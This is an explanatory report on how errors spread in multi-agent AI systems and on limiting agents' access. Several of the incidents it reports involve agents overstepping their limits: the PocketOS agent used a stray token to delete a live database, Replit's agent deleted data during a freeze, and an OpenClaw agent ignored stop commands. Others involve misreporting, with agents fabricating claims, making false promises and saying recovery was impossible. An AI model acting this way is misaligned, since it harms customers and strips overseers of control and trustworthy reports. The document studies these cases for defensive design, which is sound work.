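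The breakdown by type of error is more direct evidence that checking helps. Agents omitted information they needed in 24.1 per cent of cases when working independently and 8.3 per cent under a coordinator. Self-contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 per cent. The hybrid made calculation errors in 26.4 per cent of cases, compared with 20.9 to 24.1 per cent for a single agent, as rounding errors passed from one agent to another. More communication can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

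The kind of task mattered even more. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, a coordinated group succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for a single agent. On Minecraft planning, where each move depends on the last, every group did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time. A group of independent agents succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time. On common business tasks, the coordinator made almost no difference.

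### A linear model of propagation

An average for a whole arrangement cannot show which agent amplifies an error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately and use the results to predict what will happen to the whole chain. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task.

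Their model, called REPA, assumes that these differences grow or shrink in proportion. Leaving out random variation, the equation for one agent is:

x = M × A × f

Here f lists the differences that come from the inserted error and from upstream agents. A describes how they combine in the agent's input, M describes how the agent's own processing changes them, and x is the resulting difference in its output. This difference becomes part of f for the next agent. When agents go back and forth for several rounds, each round counts as a new step in the model.

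With only one kind of error, M × A is a single number. If it is 1, the agent passes the difference on unchanged. Three agents in a row with a value of 0.6 each leave about 22 per cent of the original difference, while three with a value of 1.2 each increase it to about 173 per cent. Adding an agent to a chain can therefore weaken an error.

The model adds up the contributions from every path, so an error that travels along several paths can grow even if each agent weakens it. Suppose an error in a shared source has a size of 0.5, and two agents each pass on 60 per cent of it. If a third agent gives full weight to both reports, its input contains a difference of 0.6. This is a simple version of the false confirmation that arises when several reports share one source.

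Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three of Alibaba's Qwen models in six arrangements, with ten sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. REPA ranked the conditions by how sensitive they would be to an inserted error, and its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. A regression that predicted the final result without modelling the agents in between reached 0.47.

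REPA ranks how strongly a system reacts to an inserted error, but it does not give the chance that a task will fail. The differences it measures are not always harmful, because the normal run may be wrong and the change may correct it, so the researchers score the severity of errors separately. The tests also used questions with definite answers. Office records may fit a linear model less well, since a small change in wording can switch a status field from "open" to "approved".

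### When a person carries the error

People also pass on agents' errors, and an error can do much more harm when someone uses their permissions to act on it. According to press reports in March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted advice internally without approval, and an employee who acted on it exposed company data.

The agent's text caused the harm only because someone with the necessary access followed it. Limiting the agent's own access to the data would not have prevented that. Nor would a rule that covered only messages to customers, because the post was internal. A person at a handoff can catch and correct an error, but only if they know the advice needs checking. An answer in an ordinary workplace discussion may look as though a colleague has already approved it.

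The case also shows why a log of an agent's tool calls may not fully record how an error spread. The log would contain the post but not the employee's decision to follow it. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need to connect it with records of what staff did in other systems.

### Finding the responsible step

It can be hard to tell where an error began once it has passed through several agents. Cemri and colleagues took a first step in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) by classifying failures in the logs of seven multi-agent systems. Their classification, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. People who applied it agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But a label such as "inadequate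 checking" doesn't identify which step to repair.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for that harder task on Who&When, a collection of failure logs they introduced. The aim was to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. The language models they tested are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

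The definition itself is hard to apply when several changes would each have prevented the failure, as in the discount run that Ma and colleagues traced, where an omission in the summary ended in a false email. After the false entry in the customer record, the next two documents correctly showed the discount as still needing approval. A later agent combined the documents and wrote that the company had approved the discount. The sales agent had noticed the missing approval earlier in the run but sent the false email anyway.

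The earliest mistake was in the summary, but the chain had partly recovered from it before the false claim appeared. Correcting the summary might have prevented this failure, as might a better status field, a rule for conflicting documents or a firmer check before sending. The right fix for a company depends on how often each problem recurs and what the repair costs. The company cannot learn either from a single log, so it would have to make the change and run the workflow again.

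REPA is one way to separate an agent's own mistakes from those it inherits. It measures how much worse each agent performs than in a normal run, subtracts the part explained by the decline of the agents upstream, and selects the agent with the largest remainder. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to the selected agents, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16 per cent. The baseline used no retrieval, so some of the gain might have come from giving the evidence to any agent.

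Newer models may also be better at reading the logs. The AI auditor that Ma and colleagues built reported a problem in all 44 test runs that contained one of the failures under study. But those logs were complete and came with the relevant policies and permissions. In contrast, each of the 100 logs from other researchers' systems had at least one message with no stated recipient.

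## When an error leaves the organisation

Once a customer has read an email, the company cannot take it back, even if it can rerun the workflow to find out where the error began. An external communication is any message, document or post that reaches someone outside the organisation and can be taken as representing it. Support replies, press pitches and comments on public websites all count, even if the agent had no authority to send them.

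An organisation can correct its own records, but it cannot reliably recall a message it has sent. The recipient may have copied the message or acted on it before a correction arrives. Changes on the sender's side do not help much either. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client instead, without any robust check that the sensitive information was gone.

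The recipient usually sees only the message. In the simulated sales office, someone at the company could have checked the meeting transcript, but the customer had only the email. A court or tribunal can also make an organisation pay for what a customer did relying on its message.

One mistake can also reach thousands of people. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 renewal letters separately, each with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong price. About 100 customers will get a wrong letter. If the agent instead writes one letter with the same chance of error and sends it to everyone, the average is still 100 wrong letters per mailing, but each mailing has a 1 per cent chance of giving all 10,000 customers the wrong price and otherwise has no errors.

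Outgoing errors fall into four kinds, and one message can contain several of them.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Would a check of the facts catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The message describes something that is not so | Yes, if the checker has the right records |
| Unauthorised promise | Nobody with the authority approved the commitment | Only if the checker knows who has to approve it |
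| Disclosure | The recipient should not have the information | No, because the information may be true |
| Unwanted message | Nobody should have sent it, whatever it contains | No, because every word may be true |

### False statements

Cursor is an AI programming tool made by Anysphere. In April 2025, an AI bot was answering some of its customer support emails under the name Sam. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users contacted support after being logged out when they switched devices. Sam replied that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but the company had no such policy. eWeek quotes Sam as writing that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

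A user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites that many programmers read, and others reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the reply was wrong and that customers could use Cursor on several machines. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem.

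The bot had therefore presented what may have been a software bug as a permanent rule. Customers who might have waited for a bug to be fixed now had a reason to leave. Some users also complained that the company had not been open about Sam being a bot. The Reddit post containing the email later disappeared, but the press had already copied its wording.

Sam answered questions and did not carry out tasks, so Goldman does not class it as an autonomous agent. Agents with email accounts have made similar mistakes on a larger scale. AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit organisation Sage gives several agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them goals. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks in 2025. Most of the emails contained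 factual errors, and one false claim grew as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it.
2. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents. Both replies were refusals.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported to the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool.
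4. The agents began to cite Heifer as a reference. One email claimed that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, which another agent had done. A different email claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool.
5. Claude Opus 4.1, whose own notes recorded the refusal, ended up describing the tool as one that Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally".

Sonnet's message to the group amplified the error, but the agents also made false claims when no misleading report had circulated beforehand. Their emails promoting a word puzzle they had built claimed that many teachers were using it, and one agent made up testimonials. The first five to ten emails were mostly accurate, so someone who checked only those could have missed the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful, but seven may be too few to show what it would have written later.

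Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

### Unauthorised promises

The organisation can still make a mistaken promise true by paying the refund or granting the discount, which it can't do with other false statements. It then has to weigh the consequences of keeping the promise against those of breaking it. The discount email in the simulated sales office created this problem, and Air Canada faced it with a real customer.

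After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a support chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes what followed. The chatbot answered questions but, as far as the decision shows, had no part in booking the flights. It told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same reply linked to a page that said the opposite, that the airline accepted no claims after travel.

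Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the refund six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and in February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still did not pay the refund. It noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

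Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been a simple scripted program, so the case is evidence about automated statements in general and cannot show how language models behave.

Agents can make promises to journalists and suppliers as well as customers. In March 2026, Semafor reported on an agent called Gaskell, which was publicising a technology networking event. Seven agents were organising the event, overseen by three people. Gaskell could send and answer emails, and it offered a Semafor reporter an "exclusive", meaning that no other outlet would get the story. The reporter asked whether other journalists had received the same offer, and they had, so Gaskell could not keep its promise to any of them.

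Another agent in the group had placed a catering order for £1,426 without approval and then lost its email access. An order is a promise to pay, and the caterer has no reason to suspect that nobody approved it. If the caterer buys the food before anyone notices the error, cancelling the order just moves the loss from the customer to the caterer.

### Disclosures

The same reporter then asked Gaskell for a list of the other journalists it had contacted. The agent refused, saying that media lists were confidential. When the reporter next asked for the raw logs of its actions, Gaskell sent the journalists' names and some of its email exchanges with them, and also revealed the catering order.

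The agent refused one wording of the request but gave the same information in response to another. The reporter was testing it but used no false identity or trick, so this was closer to an ordinary awkward question than to an attack. A customer who asks "Why did you turn me down?" could get an internal note in much the same way. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said the agents did not know the difference between public and private conversation.

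Disclosures are also harder to repair than false statements. A company can correct a wrong price with a second email, but it can't remove the other journalists' names from the reporter's inbox. Those journalists, who are the most affected, may not learn of the disclosure because they were not part of the conversation.

### Messages that nobody should have sent

On 22 December 2025, the staff of AI Village gave ten agents the goal of doing as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators, and mentions one clearly warm reply, from a chair-caning business. A Claude model wrote this account from the logs, so some details may be wrong.

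Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the raw logs to reconstruct how one email was sent. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 selected Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and found his address in the technical data attached to a code change on GitHub. Over about six minutes it typed the address, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks, then sent the message. It confirmed that the message had gone out by checking that the count in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, but no step tested whether Pike would want the email.

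Pike wrote in public that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Two other prominent programmers also complained. One of them, Guido van Rossum, wrote only "Stop". The next day, the staff told the agents to email only people who had contacted them first.

The email to Pike praised work he had really done, so checking it for false claims would probably not have stopped it. Willison argued that the fault was letting agents email strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contained mistakes. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the emails probably wasted very little of anyone's time, but that the team should have changed the agents' instructions sooner. Both points are fair. A single thank-you note takes seconds to delete, so a sender can easily ignore the total time taken from hundreds of recipients.

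Some people also blamed Anthropic, which had not run the experiment. The emails carried the name of its model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw comments from readers who were outraged at the company.

In February 2026, an agent published a far more hostile piece about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The operator's later account appears in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog.

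1. An anonymous operator set up an agent called MJ Rathbun to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts, could comment on GitHub and could publish posts on a website.
2. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib. Shambaugh closed the request because only human contributors could take on that task, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.
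3. The agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, which contained factual errors. As Willison (2026) describes, it replied to the closure with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.
4. The agent reported the negative reaction to its operator, who answered only that it should act more professionally. It later published an apology but left the attack online.
5. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward and said that nobody had reviewed the post before it appeared.

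The operator had routinely told the agent to respond to comments without asking first. The agent's instruction file contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Have strong opinions", along with a rule against behaving offensively. The agent could edit this file, so it is unclear who wrote some of the lines.

It is also uncertain how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These figures are the judgement of one person, who is well informed but was also the target. The code change, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, which supports the view that the agent acted on its own. But the operator could have sent instructions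 during that time, and no complete log is public.

An agent may also do its task correctly and then go too far. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built and gave real email and social media accounts. They asked it to report a pothole in London. Cass found an address for complaints and reported the pothole there. It then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name. The politician could not have known from the signature that Fry had not decided to write.

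### When people publish the error

Some AI errors reach the public through people. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte Australia issued a report that contained invented references. Shambaugh later wrote on The Shamblog that a reporter at the technology magazine Ars Technica had used AI that fabricated quotes. In both cases, people published the AI's text, rather than an agent releasing it on its own.

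Errors that people publish and errors that agents send may do a reader the same harm, but they need different remedies. Checking each reference could have kept the invented ones out of the Deloitte report. Stopping agents from sending messages would not have, because no agent sent the report. In the Pike case, a block on unsolicited email would have stopped the message, while a fact-check would have been little use. If MJ Rathbun's operator did approve the attack on Shambaugh, that incident also belongs mainly with the errors that people publish.

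### Who answers for the message

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. ("Agent" here has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf.) Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

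Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which required proof of five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found one because Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt.
- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
- The company was negligent. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
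- The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The fourth point was the hardest for the airline, because the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct rule. Rivers held that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Linking to the correct rule may therefore not protect a company from the effects of a chatbot's wrong answer.

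The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 based on the decision's own figures, because two of its sums are each off by C$10.

The decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in a message to an academic mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether such terms could protect a company from its chatbot's mistakes.

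Its reasoning also fits some outgoing errors better than others. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable partly because a refund within 90 days is a plausible policy. If an agent had promised a customer free flights for life, the customer would find it harder to prove that relying on the promise was reasonable. Pike was not a customer of AI Village and did not lose money by relying on the email, so a claim of negligent misrepresentation would not have helped him.

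Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The law prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI agent acted on its own, but it does not make the company liable for every wrong message. If a clinic's agent emails one patient's bill to another patient, for example, the clinic can still offer evidence that it could not have foreseen the error, that something else caused the harm, or that the software supplier was partly at fault. A patient who sues also still has to prove the rest of the claim.

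A company barred from blaming the AI's autonomy could still make much of the same argument by claiming that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that AI systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual tests. The claim should be difficult to make for common errors. After the Cursor and Air Canada cases, a company can hardly claim surprise when a support bot invents a policy. It was much harder to predict that a bug-fixing agent would attack a volunteer, at least before February 2026.

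Another California Legislature analysis gives defamatory content as an example of a harm that defendants might otherwise blame on the AI. The law could therefore matter in a case like Shambaugh's if California law applied and he could identify the operator, which the law does not help him do.

At federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has no specific rule, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, holds a similar view. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports remarks he made on 25 September 2026. He said he would resist describing agents as autonomous actors with "wills and desires of their own", and argued that a tool is not the problem when it has only carried out an instruction. He suggested that the developers who instruct agents would be liable, and that the US should use its existing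 legal tools.

Ferguson spoke after a series of incidents in which agents under test had gained unauthorised access to data. His remarks did not directly concern messages to customers, but they fit some of those messages well. AI Village's staff asked its agents for as many acts of kindness as possible, and the agents produced hundreds of emails. The remarks are harder to apply to MJ Rathbun. According to its operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, but the operator had told it to reply without asking.

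The word "developer" also leaves open which company is responsible. In the consultant's commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) imagines an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send emails without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, the employee's request alone does not explain the failure. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court ruling backs Ferguson's remarks. In 2024, Ferguson opposed holding the supplier of an AI writing service liable merely because customers could use it to deceive people.

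Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Congress has not enacted a June 2026 draft law on consumer-facing agents, and that the federal government has yet to apply its existing tools to how deployed agents behave. For now, a US company that wants to know whether it must honour a discount its agent offered without authorisation has to rely mainly on ordinary contract and consumer law, which courts have had little chance to apply to agents.

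### How often such errors happen

Reported incidents show what can happen but not how often, because the total number of cases is missing, as it is in the company surveys. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, cannot supply that total. It lists the matplotlib case as "alleged", with an unknown deployer, and groups six reports under that one incident. Its entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, likewise states that the invented policy "reportedly" led to cancellations.

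Incidents also become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Pike and Shambaugh are well known among programmers and could describe their experiences to a large audience. Gaskell happened to be writing to a reporter. Cursor's users had the same problem at the same time and compared notes online. Errors that favour the company are probably the least visible, because a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is due may accept it. Moffatt found the mistake only because the chatbot had promised money that the airline then refused to pay.

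AI Village comes closest to providing an error rate, because its staff could examine nearly all the emails that the agents tried to send. More than half of about 300 emails contained errors. But the agents were promoting their own projects, nobody reviewed their emails, and the models date from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about a support desk that answers questions from a handbook. A company could estimate its own rate by checking a random sample of its agent's sent messages against the underlying records, including messages that nobody had complained about.

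## Limiting which tools and data an agent can use

A company can limit the damage from its agent's mistakes, even if it cannot prevent them, by restricting the agent's access. For example, an agent without access to the payroll cannot delete it. The principle of least privilege is that an agent gets only the access its current task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this principle for computer programs and their users in a 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

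People often confuse three things that can stand between an agent and a harmful action:

- An instruction is text in the model's input, such as "don't delete anything without asking".
- A tool limit is a rule in the harness about which tool calls it will carry out.
- A credential limit is a rule in the other system about which requests it will accept. A credential is a password or token (a string of characters) that proves which rights the caller has.

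An instruction makes some outputs less likely, but no software enforces it. Limits on the agent's tools and credentials work whatever text the model produces. If the harness has no deletion tool, a call to delete something fails. A mail server rejects a deletion request made with a read-only token.

Limiting an agent's tools can still fail if the agent has another way to take the same action. Many programming agents can run commands on a computer, and a command can contact almost any online service. If an agent has a command line and an access token with broad permissions, it can delete a database even without a tool for that.

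### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 its founder described how an agent had deleted the company's data (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatch in its credentials.
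2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a deletion request with this token. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
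5. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the missing data.

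The project's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the rule did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The agent generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

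Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full rights. Abdelwahab, who describes the incident for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and adds that a project token can cover a single environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

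As he describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act but not what they can do there. Only a fourth method, for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, has more detailed permissions. A token for the test environment would have protected the live database. But Crane presumably needed to manage domains for live services, and a token for the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

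The agent did not need the token for its task. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in its context, however it reasons. PocketOS had not deliberately given the agent the token, so a company has to account for every credential an agent could find, including those in old files.

### Replit's database and a researcher's inbox

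In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a programming agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. SaaStr says the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze.

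The Replit agent had direct access to the live records without having to search for a credential, because the app used one database for both testing and live data. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by putting testing and live data in separate databases, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

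In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she told it to stop three times in three minutes, without effect. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

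Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue says that her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long history to fit the model's input, and that the instruction was lost in the process. Nobody has confirmed this independently. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed one.

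Her request required only permission to read emails. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it lost the instruction. A separate credential for the agent would also have let her cancel its access at the mail provider, possibly from her phone, without locking herself out.

### How agents choose between tools

The PocketOS agent looked for a more powerful credential after it ran into an obstacle. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents choose more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 544 simulated tasks offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which can do the job. For example, an agent can answer a question about a meeting by reading the calendar or by searching the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers made the narrow tools return temporary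 faults, such as connection errors.

Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30 per cent of the tasks while an untried narrow one was still available. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

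The measure is strict, because a person whose first two tools had failed might also try a different kind. But the results suggest that testing an agent only when every tool works will miss much of this behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection once the faults began. Extra training to prefer narrow tools helped substantially. A company can also leave out the broad tools, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's choice.

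### Ways to narrow access

Removing tools is only one way to limit an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels of least privilege, which would apply to a refund agent as follows:

- Tool list: the agent has a tool for refunds but none for closing accounts.
- Call: it can use the refund tool only when the current step requires a refund.
- Details: it can pay at most £50, and only to the card that paid for the order.
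- Data: an order lookup returns the price and date but leaves out the customer's home address.
- Delegation: if it asks a second agent to look up an order, that agent cannot issue refunds.

Developers may have to add their own checks on individual tool calls. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but they do not authorise each call based on the values it contains. An agent with a refund tool could therefore request a refund of £5 or £5,000 unless the developer or the payment system had set a limit.

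Access to an email account combines the rights to read, draft, change and send messages, which a company can grant separately. An agent that sorts messages needs to read them. An agent that prepares replies also needs to save drafts, but not to delete or send messages. If one tool or credential covers all four rights, an agent that only has to read can also delete and send.

Organisations can limit the amounts an agent pays, the recipients it can send to and the records it can open. A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If an agent can pay refunds of up to £50 and handles 1,000 requests a day, a repeated mistake could cost £50,000 in a day. A daily limit of £2,000 would cap that loss, although some customers with valid claims might then have to wait. An agent working on one customer's complaint can have access to only that customer's record.

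**Short-lived credentials.** The PocketOS token was still valid long after Crane had created it for another purpose. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that issues a separate token for each tool at the start of a session. Each token expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. The system also ranks tools in five tiers, from read-only to destructive, and blocks any tool above the session's current maximum tier. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes permission for each action from least privilege over the whole period an agent has access. An agent may make only permitted calls and still violate least privilege by keeping access for hours after its last legitimate use.

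When an employee asks an agent for information, the agent should be able to retrieve only what that employee is allowed to see. In the simulated offices of Ma and colleagues, attaching the employee's permissions to the request stopped the leaks in the retest. But an agent does not need all of the employee's permissions for every task. An agent summarising a meeting for a finance director, for example, does not need to be able to approve payments. Noyan therefore caps the permissions for each role, limits them further according to the current task, and forbids some combinations of permissions.

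Agents that pass work to other agents need a limit on access too. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness that sets the maximum access for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results. An agent can request access for a helper when it delegates a subtask, but the helper's access must stay within that maximum.

Permissions can combine across separate agents, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines at the design stage. For example, one agent might be able to read salary data but not send email, while another can send email but not read salary data. If the first can pass messages to the second, salary data can leave the company even though neither agent has both permissions.

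A shared payment limit, like the one that fixed the compensation workflow, works only if the payment system checks the total and reserves the money in one operation. Suppose a customer with a $40 limit has already received $30, and two agents request $10 each at the same moment. If the system checks both requests before it records either payment, both pass and the total reaches $50.

An agent in a test environment can make mistakes on copies of the data. This protects the live system only if the agent can't reach any credentials that work on it. The PocketOS agent was in a test environment when it deleted the live database. Yue's test inbox was safe to experiment on, but it was too small to show what would happen with her real one. A good test copy should be separate from the live system and about as large and messy as the live data.

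### Permissions for the discount request

The simulated discount request shows how such limits would work together. The table gives one possible, untested set of permissions for its six agents.

| Agent | Can read | Can change or send | Error this stops | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal agent | The meeting transcript | A summary of this deal | It changes the customer record directly | The summary omits that the support is tentative |
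| Customer-record agent | The summary and transcript | The note, but no status that reports a review or decision | It marks the request as reviewed | The note is misleading |
| Forecast agent | The record and any committee decision | This deal's entry in the forecast | It changes another deal's forecast | The forecast for this deal is too high |
| Communications agent | The record and any committee decision | A draft email | It sends the email itself | The draft claims that the company approved the discount |
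| Sales agent | The draft, the record and any committee decision | An email to this customer | It sends the email to another customer | The right customer receives a false statement |
| Finance review agent | Applications to the committee | Decisions on those applications | It approves a discount without an application | It approves a poor application |

In the run that Ma and colleagues traced, these permissions would not have prevented the omission in the deal summary, because the deal agent must be able to write summaries. They would have kept the "reviewed" status out of the customer record, because only the committee's own system could set it. The customer could still have received a false email, since an agent that is allowed to write to customers can write something untrue.

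The table also gives some agents more access than they had in the simulation. It lets the customer-record agent check the summary against the transcript, and the sales agent check the draft against the record. Too little access can cause errors, as it did for the general analyst in the contract workflow. A company therefore has reason to grant read access more freely than write access, except where the information is confidential.

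### Undoing mistakes

Any set of permissions will allow some harmful actions, so it matters whether the company can reverse them. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April 2026. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both.

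A delay before deletion becomes permanent helps only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and staff discover the loss at 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay must be longer than 64 hours for them to recover it. The delay also has to cover backups. Railway's system had deleted the volume's backups along with the volume, or at least made them appear unavailable, and the company has since added a delay for deleting backups too.

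Backups are most useful when the agent has no credential that can change or delete them. Crane objected that PocketOS's ordinary backups were stored in the volume they were meant to protect. To keep a business running, backups must also be quick to find and restore. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups, but PocketOS went more than 30 hours without knowing whether Railway could recover the data.

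Staff should also test the restoration process themselves. Replit's agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he might have lost the data if he had believed it.

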